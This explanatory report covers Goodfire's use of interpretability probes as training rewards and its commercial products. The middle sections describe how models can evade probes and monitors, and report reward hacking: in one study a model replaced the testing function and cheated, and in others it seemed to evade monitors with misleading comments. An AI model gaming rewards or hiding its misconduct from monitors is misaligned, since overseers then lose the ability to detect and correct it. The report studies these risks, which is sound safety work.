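Goodfire's main experiment with rewards is about hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. Rewarding a model for getting facts right takes a lot of work, because someone has to look up every claim. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) replaced most of that work with probes on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

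They had Gemma write long answers to questions about subjects such as law, biology and history, drawn from a set of about 20,000. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model with access to web search, labelled the claims as true or false. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations. The full procedure works like this:

1. One probe marks the factual claims in an answer.
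2. Another estimates how likely each claim is to be false. Its AUROC on test data was 0.94.
3. If a claim looks doubtful, a separate prompt asks Gemma to keep it, retract it or correct it.
4. Gemma writes several responses, and two further probes score them, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the higher-scoring responses more likely.

Gemma's activations contain information about errors that Gemma goes on to make. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the work, suggests some reasons why the model makes these errors anyway. Models need to be able to make things up when they write fiction, and may not be certain that a user wants strict accuracy. Post-training may also have rewarded fluent, confident answers because checking them was too expensive.

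The reward has three parts:

reward = probe score × legibility × relevance

The original Gemma scores each response for legibility and relevance. Multiplying these scores by the probe score makes it harder to get a high reward from the probe score alone. For example, a response with a probe score of 0.9, a legibility of 1 and a relevance of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.09.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. The $3,800 doesn't include the labels used to train the probes, which a developer pays for once.

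### What the 58% reduction consists of

The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Of every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer false claims without help. Another 35 disappeared because Goodfire inserted corrections into the answer while Gemma was still writing it, which stopped some errors from leading to others and apparently made the model write more carefully. Correcting or retracting individual claims removed a net 13 more.

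Much of the 58% reduction in hallucinations doesn't depend on using a probe as a reward. When the researchers ran the same monitor on Gemma without this training and inserted the monitor's corrections, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. The 58% also relies on generating 32 possible responses to each doubtful claim and using the probes to choose between them, although the result was only slightly worse without this step. The 58% is a reasonable figure for a company that wants fewer false statements and is willing to run the whole system, but the 10% better measures how much training changed the model's unaided behaviour. Goodfire's customer page, *Large Language Models*, advertises the 58% without this breakdown.

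The system still misses many errors. As the trained model wrote its answers, the monitor caught 56% of the remaining hallucinations, and 15% of its alarms were false. The model corrected 22% of the caught hallucinations, properly retracted 36% and mishandled the other 42%.

Prasad and colleagues checked several ways the model might have earned its reward without becoming more accurate, such as by making fewer claims or giving answers that were worse in other respects. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer on average, compared with 63.6 before training. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same, apart from a two-point drop on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

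The main weakness in these checks is that Gemini both labelled the training data and graded the results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemma had learned to make the kind of false claim that Gemini tends to accept, the evaluation would have missed it. The researchers audited the labels by hand, which lowers this risk but doesn't remove it.

### The case against training on a detector

Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) that developers should never train a model against the methods they use to detect its misbehaviour. The essay discusses a study in which OpenAI used a monitor to read a model's written reasoning and find faulty tasks. OpenAI then tried lowering the reward whenever the monitor flagged the model's reasoning. The model cheated somewhat less, but the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the model had stopped writing down its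 intentions. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on written reasoning.

The same thing can happen even more easily with activations. The toy probe from the start of this reference, with weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −2) and offset b = −0.5, gave the activations h = (2, −1, 0.5) a score of 0.73. If training can calculate how the score depends on each activation, it can move h in the direction opposite to w. Subtracting half of w gives h = (1.25, −1.25, 1.5), and the score falls to about 0.10. If later layers adjust to the shift, the model can produce exactly the same text as before.

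How easily a model can evade a probe depends on how the developer uses the score:

| Use of the score | How a fault could survive |
|---|---|
| An engineer gets an alert and repairs the task | Engineers overlook it, or keep the versions that raise the fewest alerts |
| Training ignores flagged attempts | Undetected cheating still earns its full reward |
| Flagged attempts lose reward | Undetected cheating earns more than detected cheating |
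| A probe on a frozen copy sets the reward | The model writes text that misleads the copy |
| Training adjusts the weights directly to lower the probe's score | The activations move away from the probe's direction |

Goodfire used a frozen copy of the original Gemma, whose weights never changed. The model being trained wrote a correction, the frozen copy read it, and the probes scored the copy's activations. The model being trained received only a single number for each correction, and it could not raise that number by changing its own activations unless the text changed too.

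This makes the probe similar to an ordinary reward model, which a model can learn to exploit by writing text that scores well for the wrong reasons. The frozen copy doesn't prevent that. Prasad and colleagues argue that their probes are less prone to such mistakes, because a small probe can learn only simple patterns and uses concepts that the model already represents.

After training, the researchers moved the reward probes from the frozen copy to the trained model, where they worked equally well. Goodfire concludes that it was far easier for the model to change its behaviour than its representations. The experiment doesn't really test this, because the model would have gained no reward by disguising its representations. It does show that training did not accidentally make the probes less effective, which matters to anyone who wants to keep using them as monitors.

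### Intentional design and its critics

Goodfire presents the hallucination work as a first step towards "intentional design". In the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, defines this as using interpretability to shape what a model learns from each training example. He compares ordinary training to guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, change something and try again. The preference-data interventions described in the previous section are part of the same programme.

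In one example, a model trained on maths solutions written in pirate slang gets better at maths but also starts talking like a pirate. Goodfire can use SAE features to break the proposed change to the model into parts, some for maths and others for the slang. In principle, a developer could then keep only the maths parts. Deleting the pirate parts from each update doesn't work, because the examples still reward the slang and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's general rule is therefore not to fight gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights to improve the model's score. Developers should change what training rewards instead of trying to block the model from learning what is rewarded.

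McGrath agrees that training directly against a probe can teach a model to fool it, but says fairly simple precautions have worked so far. The frozen copy remained effective through billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026), an interview with McGrath and Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, McGrath conceded that it might not remain effective through hundreds of billions. When Goodfire trained harder, the model began to write nonsense before there was any sign that it had fooled the probe, and the team stopped there. This is somewhat reassuring about evasion, but the nonsense may also point to a problem with the reward.

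A deeper objection is that using interpretability in training weakens it as an independent check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed keeping it as a test set that is never used in training. A reassuring result from an internal test is more believable if nobody has trained the model to produce one. Today's trial-and-error training has this advantage, which McGrath leaves out when comparing it with guesswork.

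McGrath proposes using different tools for training and testing. Probes and SAEs need little compute and would suit training, while slower methods, such as agents that investigate a model at length, could test it before release. This would help if the tools fail in different ways. McGrath admits that many of them rely on the same assumptions about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent they can be. If a model learned to represent deception in an unusual way, several tools might miss it at once.

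Goodfire's advice is more cautious than its essay might suggest. In the interview, McGrath said that developers should not yet use these techniques to train a frontier model, and wanted auditing games to confirm first that investigators could still find hidden faults. Balsam wouldn't recommend them for making a model less deceptive and said there may be some faults that nobody should ever use them to fix. Hallucinations are a safer fault to start with because anyone can check the facts afterwards. Balsam also pointed out that Goodfire sells monitors for models in use, so training methods that made models unreadable would hurt its own business.

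### Direct tests of evasion

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests the riskiest arrangement, in which training adjusts the weights directly to lower a probe's score. The researchers, most of them in Zurich and Tübingen, worked with three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to make two of them less willing to help with harmful requests and the third more honest. For a single probe with raw score z (the value before the sigmoid), the penalty on each token was:

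penalty = max(0, 1 + z)

The penalty is 3 for a score of 2 and zero for a score of −1 or lower, so training stops pushing the activations once they are clearly on the harmless side.

The researchers compared a probe with fixed weights to one that they kept updating as the model changed. The fixed probe, which they call "frozen", read the activations of the model under training. Goodfire used a different safeguard and froze the whole model that the probe read.

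With the fixed probe, the penalty fell to zero but the models kept complying with harmful requests, as critics had predicted. Their average harmfulness stayed above 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially, and the third model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the design of the probe. Adjusting the weights through a probe, which McGrath had dismissed as an "extremely bad idea", thus worked when the probe was updated as the model changed.

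The researchers then trained new probes on the finished models to check whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. The AUROC was 0.85–0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88–0.89 in the original models, and 0.98–0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. The models had therefore not erased these concepts from their activations. However, this test used labelled texts from existing datasets. A model may still recognise harmful text in its input while representing its own misconduct in a way the new probes would miss.

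The less harmful models openly refused at most 1% of harmful requests. Many of their responses were garbled, and one model answered a request for a bomb-making tutorial with a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" dish is a very tasty one. The penalty defined what the activations should avoid but not what a good answer looks like, so a developer would probably want to combine it with ordinary training on refusals. The more honest model, however, stayed coherent and challenged false claims in the prompts.

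*Steering RL Training* (2025), a project that Nanda and Josh Engels advised, tested a milder use of a probe on reward hacking. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, programming problems with a loophole that let it replace the function used to test its answers. Without a countermeasure, the trained model cheated on 79% of the test problems. When the researchers reduced the reward for attempts that a probe flagged, it cheated on none of them in any of three training runs. The probe's score affected only the reward, so training could not directly optimize the activations to change that score.

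Surprisingly, the probe was right only about 80% of the time during training, yet it did better than an artificial monitor that was right 90% of the time. With the artificial monitor, cheating broke out in one of three runs. Some simple arithmetic helps to explain how cheating can survive a good monitor:

average reward for cheating = R − p × P

Here R is the reward for passing the tests, p is the share of cheating that the monitor catches, and P is the penalty. If R and P are both 1 and the monitor catches 90% of cheating, the average reward for cheating is 0.1. An honest attempt that fails gets no reward, so cheating is still the better strategy on a hard problem. A penalty of 1.2 would lower the average to −0.08. The researchers saw this problem in the failed run, and suspect that the probe did better because it also detected early signs of cheating.

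The researchers also compared the probe with Claude Haiku 4.5 as a judge. Haiku's accuracy fell to about 50% during training. Its penalties still discouraged cheating because it caught most of the real cases, but it also penalized so many honest attempts that the model learned less about programming. The researchers had limited Haiku's time and budget, so a better judge might well have closed the gap. Recording activations for the probe required a fifth graphics processor and lengthened a run from about 3 hours to 3.5, which together increased processor time by roughly 45%. The researchers expect better software to reduce this.

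The runs where cheating did break out showed tentative signs of evasion. The monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points between the start and end of those runs. In one, the model's answers grew longer, and the judge was less accurate on long answers. The model also added more comments to its code, some of them misleading. With so few runs, the researchers could not tell whether the model was learning to evade the monitors or the changes had another cause.

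Other researchers have caused evasion on purpose. McGrath and Balsam cite work by FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, in which some training setups led models to hide the signal and others didn't. They say the quality of the probe matters a great deal, since an inaccurate probe puts little pressure on a model to change its behaviour. These results make a complete ban on training with internal signals hard to justify in research. They give much less support for using such signals on a frontier model, because the models were all small and the researchers already knew how to measure the faults.

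### Finding a fault and training against it

An alert is less risky than a penalty because it lets an engineer fix the task the model is exploiting. When OpenAI's staff patched the faulty tasks, cheating no longer earned a reward, so the model had nothing to gain by hiding it. A penalty leaves the loophole open, and the model can still earn the reward by cheating in a way the monitor doesn't recognise. Developers who can repair a task should therefore usually do that first. Penalties are more tempting for faults such as hallucination, where there is no single loophole to close.

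Engineers may still end up selecting a model that the probe can't read if they repeatedly discard checkpoints that raise alerts and continue from the others. A few such choices influence the model much less than thousands of automatic updates, but a developer could guard against this effect by keeping some probes out of these decisions.

Developers can also use a detector during training without penalising what it finds. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, let the model learn from detected cheating but confine that learning to a separate set of weights, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this could also prevent kinds of cheating the monitor had missed, presumably because the model had learned them in the same weights. They tested it only on small models with simple monitors.

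Goodfire's work at OpenAI clearly includes alerts, but the published terms leave open whether any probe will feed into a reward.

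## What interpretability startups sell, and whether debugging is what buyers want

OpenAI brought in Goodfire partly to help debug its training runs, but most of Goodfire's earlier customers and partners did not come to it for debugging. One wanted to filter personal data out of users' messages, and several wanted to know what a scientific model had learned. Goodfire's products have nevertheless moved towards debugging, from a first product that was mainly for changing how a finished model behaves.

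### Ember and the market for steering

In December 2024, Goodfire launched Ember, an online service for working with SAE features. A developer could send text to either of two open Meta models, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, see which features became active, and strengthen or weaken them to change the reply.

Choosing the right features in a large model is hard, so Ember gave users three ways to do it. They could search the feature labels, or supply two sets of example conversations, one with the behaviour they wanted and one with the behaviour they didn't, and get a ranking of the features that distinguished them. With Auto Steer, they described the behaviour in a short prompt, and the software picked the features and how strongly to adjust each one.

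Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, describes several demonstrations in its profile of Goodfire. In one, a developer suppressed features for celebrities, and the model then described Brad Pitt only as "a very interesting character". In another, a feature that detects requests for code switched the model to a longer set of programming instructions. In May 2025 Goodfire added a tool for an image model. Users paint concepts onto a 16-by-16 grid, and the model generates a matching picture.

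Most of these uses are customisation, meaning that the model works properly but the developer wants it to behave differently in a particular product. An engineer can often do that by writing instructions in the system prompt. The case for Ember was stronger with jailbreaks, which can defeat such instructions. A developer could have Ember strengthen the model's refusal feature when features typical of a jailbreak became active. Goodfire says this made a model much more resistant without affecting its performance, speed or cost. The company also built a classifier for the mood of financial news from three features, including "business expansion", and it was right 75% of the time. A person can understand how this classifier works, but a bank would probably want a more accurate one.

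Ember's prices limited how much Goodfire could earn from it. Contrary Research reports prices of $0.35 per million tokens for the smaller model and $1.90 for the larger one, with a limit of 50,000 tokens a minute for each organisation. A customer that used the larger model continuously at that limit for 30 days would process 2.16 billion tokens and pay about $4,100. Big customers could presumably negotiate a higher limit, but self-service steering could not have become a large business at those rates. Goodfire also released its SAEs for both models to the public in January 2025, so anyone with enough computing power could do similar work without paying for Ember.

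### Silico and the move to debugging

Goodfire introduced Silico in April 2026 for companies that train or fine-tune their own models. Its product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*, describes a "health check" that looks for problems in a model's internal representations, such as undertraining, features that collapse into one another, and bottlenecks where information gets lost. Goodfire also promises that Silico will find confounders, which are things that correlate with the right answer in the training data but don't cause it. For instance, a model that reads medical scans might learn to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

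In Silico, an AI agent plans experiments, runs them and reports the results, while the developer's team works in a shared environment for training and debugging. Individual researchers can download Silico for macOS, and companies can install it on their own infrastructure and get consulting support, according to the research firm Verdantix.

Goodfire's staff first built Silico for their own use. In *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Dan Balsam, the host says enterprise customers pay $1,000 per seat per month. Goodfire also sells research engagements, in which its engineers work on a customer's model, and these can easily cost seven figures. A $1 million engagement brings in about as much as 83 Silico seats do in a year.

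The customer also has to pay for computing, a cost that matters more as models get larger. Training an SAE requires recording the model's activations on a large amount of text. At 100 tokens per second, recording 3 billion tokens would take about a year. Goodfire therefore adapted SGLang, open-source software for running large models efficiently, to handle a model with a trillion parameters. It considers tens of thousands of tokens per second necessary for practical work at that scale. At 20,000 tokens per second, the same job takes about 42 hours, though it needs a large and expensive cluster.

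Goodfire says in its funding announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it has begun to put more effort into training. It gives its belief in intentional design as the reason. Its chief executive, Eric Ho, also argues for intentional design in Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*.

Goodfire probably had commercial reasons too. At launch, Ember worked only with models that Goodfire had already trained SAEs for, so it was little use to a company with its own model. A company that builds its own model also has a larger problem to solve than one that wants a chatbot to sound friendlier, and it can change the training data once it knows the cause. By September 2026, every product in the menu on Goodfire's website was a version of Silico for language models, life sciences, or robotics and vision.

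According to The Cognitive Revolution, Goodfire has been working to extend its method for analysing preference data to reinforcement learning. Besides discarding a bad attempt, a developer could identify a feature that the attempt would strengthen and prevent training from strengthening it.

### Rakuten's filter for personal data

The best-documented sale is a monitor. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from users' messages to its AI agents before passing the messages on. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which staff from both companies wrote, describes how the filter works:

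1. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads each message alongside the main model that answers the user.
2. An SAE splits the small model's activations into 32,768 features.
3. A classifier uses those features to decide whether each token belongs to a name, an address, a phone number, an email or none of these.

The developers couldn't train on customers' real personal data, so they trained the filter on artificial messages and tested it on real ones. Recall, the share of personal details that the filter catches, mattered most because a missed address gets through. Probes on SAE features generalized to the real messages much better than probes on raw activations did.

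This surprised Goodfire, because Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had found the opposite for harmful prompts. Goodfire suggests several explanations. The gap between artificial and real messages may have been larger than in earlier studies, and Goodfire's SAE had fewer features relative to the model's size. Many of the messages were also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support. On English text alone, the SAE probes had no advantage over ordinary ones.

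The developers also compared the filter with language models that had instructions to find personal data. They used the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A filter with a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.94, for example, has an F1 of 0.96. The SAE probe had that score, while Llama 3.1 8B scored only 0.51 when prompted to do the same job. Larger models could match the probe but cost between 10 times (GPT-5 Mini) and 500 times (Claude Opus 4.1) as much.

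The difference between 51% and 96% overstates the benefit of looking inside the model, because the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not. A fairer comparison is with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model that the developers trained on the same task. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each personal detail, and beat it when finding at least half of the detail was enough. When discussing why anyone would use a probe instead, Goodfire acknowledges that in some contexts they shouldn't.

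The better argument for probes is that developers can easily add more of them. Once the small model is processing every message, a second probe to detect insults or medical information takes almost no extra computation and leaves the existing probe unchanged. With DeBERTa, the developers would have to either retrain the model and check that it hadn't got worse at its old task, or run a second model.

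Rakuten deployed the filter on its agent platform. Goodfire's customer story, *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, connects the filter with Rakuten's 44 million monthly users in Japan. That figure covers Rakuten's services in general, and the number who talk to its agents may be much smaller. The filter is a good example of interpretability as a product, but Rakuten could not use it to debug an agent that gives bad answers, because it reads the activations of a separate model from the one that answers customers.

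### Science and the small number of debugging cases

Goodfire's scientific partners want to get new knowledge out of a model. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, trained a model called Evo 2 on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire trained an SAE on one of its layers and found features for known structures, such as the boundaries between the protein-coding and non-coding parts of a gene. Contrary Research reports that most of the features matched known genomic concepts well when Goodfire tested them on a full genome.

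Finding known structures mainly shows that the method works. Goodfire says it also identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease by studying a model from the company Prima Mente. The model works with epigenetic data (chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active). Goodfire calls this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, though outside scientists are better placed to judge that claim. In 2025 the company also announced partnerships in materials science, with Radical AI, and in genomic medicine. It names Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic as partners, but the announcement gives no measured results for either.

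Customers who came for debugging are harder to find. On its home page, Goodfire's *Understand and debug your AI model*, the company puts its work under the headings "understand", "debug" and "design". The debugging examples are:

- Language models sometimes know their final answer but keep writing out their reasoning. Probes could detect this and stop them early, which saved up to 68% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy.
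- Goodfire studied EchoJEPA, a model trained on ultrasound videos of the heart, and found which features reflected real clinical understanding of motion and anatomy.
- A robotics team had a model that behaved unstably, and Goodfire traced the behaviour to brittle internal features.

Only the robotics example is debugging, and Goodfire doesn't name the team or report whether a repair worked. Saving tokens makes a model that already works cheaper to run. The heart study checked whether a model had learned the right things, which may be very valuable in medicine but is closer to inspection than debugging.

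The table sorts the cases by the job the customer wanted done.

| Customer or partner | Job | Type of use | Reported result | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten | Filter personal data from messages to AI agents | Monitoring | In use, with an F1 of 96% | Goodfire and Rakuten staff |
| Arc Institute | Find out what a DNA model has learned | Scientific discovery | Features for known genomic structures | Goodfire and Contrary Research; published in *Nature* |
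| Prima Mente | Study a model of epigenetic data | Scientific discovery | A new class of Alzheimer's biomarkers | Goodfire only |
| Radical AI | Advance materials science | Scientific discovery | None given | Goodfire only |
| Haize Labs | Provoke and reduce harmful outputs through steering | Customisation and testing | No figures | Goodfire and Contrary Research |
| An unnamed robotics team | Explain unstable behaviour | Debugging | Traced to brittle features | Goodfire only |
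| OpenAI | Monitor and debug training runs, improve alignment | Debugging and monitoring | None yet | OpenAI |

The list mixes paying customers with research partners, and Goodfire doesn't say who pays. Apollo Research, also an early user of Ember, may have had free or discounted access as a safety organisation. Goodfire plans special prices and grants for safety researchers who want to use Silico. More than 200 researchers used Goodfire's technology at a hackathon in November 2024, which shows interest but probably brought in little revenue.

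Goodfire did its most thorough debugging work, on Olmo's preference data, without a customer. Ai2 describes Goodfire as a user of its open models. The work is a good advertisement for Silico and could persuade companies to buy it, but it isn't evidence that any has.

The list is also biased against debugging. Rakuten can say publicly that it protects customers' data, but a company that paid Goodfire to diagnose a failing model would probably prefer not to say so. Contrary Research says that Ember supports internal evaluation at several frontier developers, but doesn't name them. So confidential debugging work could be a larger part of Goodfire's revenue than the public cases suggest.

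### Other companies

Other startups in the field seem to have chosen their markets differently. Contrary Research profiled several of them in 2025.

| Company | What it offers | Does it use a model's activations? | Closest type of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilde | Infrastructure for training interpretability tools; earlier, a pipeline for controlling models with SAEs | Yes | Customisation |
| Reticular | Tools for understanding and steering models of proteins | Yes | Scientific discovery |
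| Wisent | Guardrails that detect and change behaviour through activations | Yes | Monitoring and customisation |
| Weights & Biases | Dashboards that track models and training settings | Not to find features | Debugging |

Tilde released its Sieve pipeline a week before Goodfire launched Ember. Goodfire cites Tilde's results as a case in which SAE features beat ordinary probes when there was little training data. Tilde later turned to infrastructure that spreads the work of recording activations and training the tools over many uses. Wisent focused instead on speed, with filters that learn from small sets of contrasting examples and that a developer can deploy within minutes.

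None of these three appears to sell debugging of training runs as its main product. Weights & Biases, founded in 2017, comes close without using SAEs. Its dashboards help developers compare experiments and choose settings. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, bought it in March 2025. Developers do pay for help in understanding their training runs, but so far they have mostly paid for charts of ordinary metrics. To be worth buying, a new tool would have to find enough faults that those charts miss.

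These profiles are more than a year old, and small companies change direction quickly. Goodfire was still charging by the token for steering when Contrary Research wrote them.

### What a caught fault is worth

The best argument for selling debugging is that mistakes in a large model are expensive. The numbers in the following example are invented, except for the price of Silico and the rough cost of an engagement.

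Suppose a company trains one large model a year. There is a 20% chance that the run contains a fault serious enough to require a rerun. If there is such a fault, there is a 25% chance that Silico catches it in time and that no cheaper method would have. The chance that the tool saves the company a rerun is therefore 0.2 × 0.25 = 5%. The tool pays for itself when:

chance of saving a rerun × cost of a rerun > cost of the tool

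Five seats cost $60,000 a year. If the tool has a 5% chance of preventing a rerun in that year, the purchase breaks even when a rerun costs $1.2 million (0.05 × $1.2 million = $60,000). If the staff time and computing needed to use the tool add $190,000, the total is $250,000, and a rerun has to cost $5 million for the lab to break even.

| What the company buys | Cost per year | Break-even cost of a rerun, 5% chance | Break-even cost of a rerun, 1% chance |
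|---|---|---|---|
| Five seats, licence only | $60,000 | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| Five seats with staff time and computing | $250,000 | $5 million | $25 million |
| A research engagement | $1 million | $20 million | $100 million |

A frontier laboratory can easily afford even the engagement. A small company might still justify a single seat for one month, since the $1,000 fee breaks even if it brings a 5% chance of saving a $20,000 training run. Staff time is probably a bigger obstacle than the licence, because an engineer who spends two weeks learning to interpret features costs the company several times as much.

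The result depends almost entirely on the 25% chance of saving a rerun, which nobody has measured. That figure makes no deduction for faults that the loss curve, a data search or a language model reading transcripts would have caught anyway. In the blind tests, cheaper methods often found the planted fault just as well, so the true chance could be much lower. If it is 1%, a company would have to spend $25 million on a run before five properly staffed seats made financial sense.

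The example also ignores false alarms. If a rerun costs $10 million, the tool saves $500,000 a year on average. A 10% chance that it leads the company to pause a good run, costing $1 million in idle chips and lost time, reduces those savings by $100,000. After paying $250,000 for the tool and the staff, the company is still $150,000 ahead, but a slightly less accurate tool would cost more than it saves.

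However, a fault that reaches customers may cost far more than rerunning the training, and some developers can't afford a rerun at all. The developers of 801-30B-A3B couldn't, though they got their early warnings from pilot models and ordinary metrics.

### Who would pay for debugging, and how often

The companies that would lose the most from a failed training run have the least need for an outside supplier. Few companies train frontier models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, with access to training data that the companies would hesitate to give a startup. OpenAI is an important exception. The Information reported that it held talks with Goodfire during the security breaches, which suggests that a serious enough failure can lead even a large laboratory to seek outside help. But a supplier with one or two very large debugging customers is in a weak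 position, because a customer can hire the supplier's researchers, build its own version of the product or buy the company.

The remaining potential customers are companies that train specialised models, and Goodfire's case for selling to them is stronger than it first appears. When a chatbot misbehaves, an engineer can read what it wrote and do much of the debugging with simple black-box methods. But nobody can tell from reading a DNA sequence that the model has learned something wrong, and the same is true to some extent of a robot's movements or a proposed material. A biology company is also less likely than Anthropic to employ anyone who knows how to train an SAE.

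In these fields, debugging and discovery require much of the same work. If a model predicts a disease accurately, its developers need to know whether it has found real biology, which would be a discovery, or a quirk of the dataset, which would be a fault to fix. A company may not know which it is paying for until the analysis is finished. Goodfire offers life-science companies both, so its revenue from them would be hard to divide between debugging and discovery even with access to its accounts.

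Monitoring has the advantage that customers need it every day. A debugging job ends when the engineers find the fault, and the customer may not have another until its next model. Rakuten's filter must check messages as long as people write to its agents. As a rough illustration, a company that passed 100 billion tokens a month through a detector at Ember's price for the smaller model would pay $35,000 a month, the same as for 35 seats of Silico. Goodfire hasn't published what Rakuten pays, and a customer of that size would surely negotiate.

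Probes are cheap, which attracts customers but also limits what Goodfire can charge for them. Rakuten had a trained DeBERTa model that performed about as well, and a customer with competent engineers can train its own probes on an open model, so Goodfire would need to keep adding detectors that customers can't easily build. Its probes for reward hacking are promising because they could run throughout a customer's training and lead to debugging work whenever they raise an alarm.

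Balsam is fairly optimistic about monitoring, but told The Cognitive Revolution that developers will ultimately have to control what models learn during training. Balsam may be right about the technology even if most customers want to buy something else. So far, Goodfire has advertised debugging most prominently, but its named customers and partners have mostly wanted a monitor or a scientific result. The largest payments could still come from debugging, since one contract with a frontier laboratory might bring in more than dozens of ordinary subscriptions. A breakdown of Goodfire's revenue by type of work would settle the question, but the company does not publish one.

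## Who pays for interpretability and what they get

Goodfire has published much more about the money it has raised than about what it earns. It announced three investment rounds between August 2024 and February 2026, totaling $207 million. AI laboratories also pay for interpretability through their own teams, and donors and governments support some of the work done elsewhere. These funders want different things in return, and only some want help with debugging.

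### Laboratories, donors and governments

The laboratories' own teams built most of the tools and wrote most of the case reports, but the cost of their work is hard to estimate. In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability, but he gave no amount. The company itself might struggle to calculate one, since the people who examine Claude's activations may also do other safety work, and their experiments run on the same chips as the company's other work. A hypothetical team of 50, at $1 million per person each year for pay and computing, would cost $50 million a year, as much as Goodfire raised in its second round.

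A laboratory that pays for interpretability gets tools that fit its own models, and it decides what to publish. Amodei's essay set a goal for 2027 that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". In December 2026, Lindsey still did not consider the monitors that read Claude's activations reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so Anthropic will probably miss that goal unless progress speeds up a lot.

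Non-profit organisations pay for some of the work that companies later use. Ai2 released the data and checkpoints that Goodfire needed for its experiments on preference data, and Goodfire is now building the resulting method into Silico, its commercial platform. Transluce, another non-profit, accepts no payment from OpenAI for its six-week assessment, so it has to fund its staff's time from other sources. The UK AI Security Institute, which released Transect, is publicly funded. Interpretability is one of several activities at organisations like these, so it is hard to tell how much they spend on it.

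Amodei asked governments for rules rather than research grants. He thought it was too early to require companies to examine their models' internals, because nobody yet knew what such a law should include. He proposed instead that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. This could increase spending on the tools at little public cost, since companies would not want to report that they don't use interpretability. He also wanted export controls on chips to slow China down and give interpretability time to mature. Those controls would also protect American developers, including Anthropic, from competition.

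### What Goodfire told its investors

Debugging was part of Goodfire's pitch from the beginning. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, wrote that the startup was building tools to help developers debug AI systems, which could reduce the need for expensive retraining and trial-and-error prompting. Goodfire launched Ember, its steering service, four months later, so its first investors backed the idea of debugging before the company had a product for it.

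| Round | Announced | Amount | Lead investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 15 August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners |
| Series A | 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures |
| Series B | 5 February 2026 | $150 million, at a $1.25 billion valuation | B Capital |

As evidence of demand, Deng cited a McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one negative consequence of unintended model behaviour. This suggests many companies have faults to fix, but not that they would pay someone to look for the cause in a model's activations.

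Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* made a similar case. Eric Ho, the company's chief executive, said that nobody knows how to fix AI models because nobody understands the mechanisms behind their failures. By the Series B, debugging was one part of a larger plan. Goodfire named two main uses for its platform, designing models intentionally and making scientific discoveries, and promised to keep investing in basic research. Investors are probably paying for much of that research, since customers have little reason to.

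Anthropic invested in Goodfire's Series A, and Amodei publicly explained the investment in terms of safety, calling interpretability "among the best bets" for making neural networks understandable and steerable. An investor with this motive may accept a lower expected profit, so the Series A is weaker evidence of expected sales than a purely financial investment would be. Goodfire did not say how much Anthropic invested. Its list of Series B investors does not name Anthropic, but the list ends with "and others".

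### What a $1.25 billion valuation means

A startup's valuation is the price investors pay per share multiplied by the total number of shares, not the amount they invest. Goodfire's Series B investors paid $150 million. If the company's $1.25 billion valuation includes that money, they bought 12% of the company. If it doesn't, the company was worth $1.4 billion after the round and they bought about 10.7%. Investors in rounds like this also often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders, in which case ordinary shares are worth less than the price the investors paid per share.

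Investors who pay this price are betting on what the company could become. A simple version of the calculation is:

value needed if the company succeeds = valuation today × return wanted / chance of success

Suppose investors want to triple their money on average and think Goodfire has a 25% chance of success, with nothing left over if it fails. Goodfire would have to become worth $15 billion ($1.25 billion × 3 / 0.25). If the market valued it at ten times its annual sales, it would need sales of $1.5 billion a year. That is 125,000 seats of Silico at $1,000 a month each, or 1,500 research engagements a year at $1 million each. If the chance of success is 50%, the company needs half the sales.

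These assumptions are invented, but almost any reasonable ones imply sales far beyond what a small debugging business could make. Few companies train their own models, and fewer would buy a thousand seats. The investors must therefore expect something more, such as monitors that run on everything a customer's model produces, valuable scientific discoveries, or a few enormous contracts.

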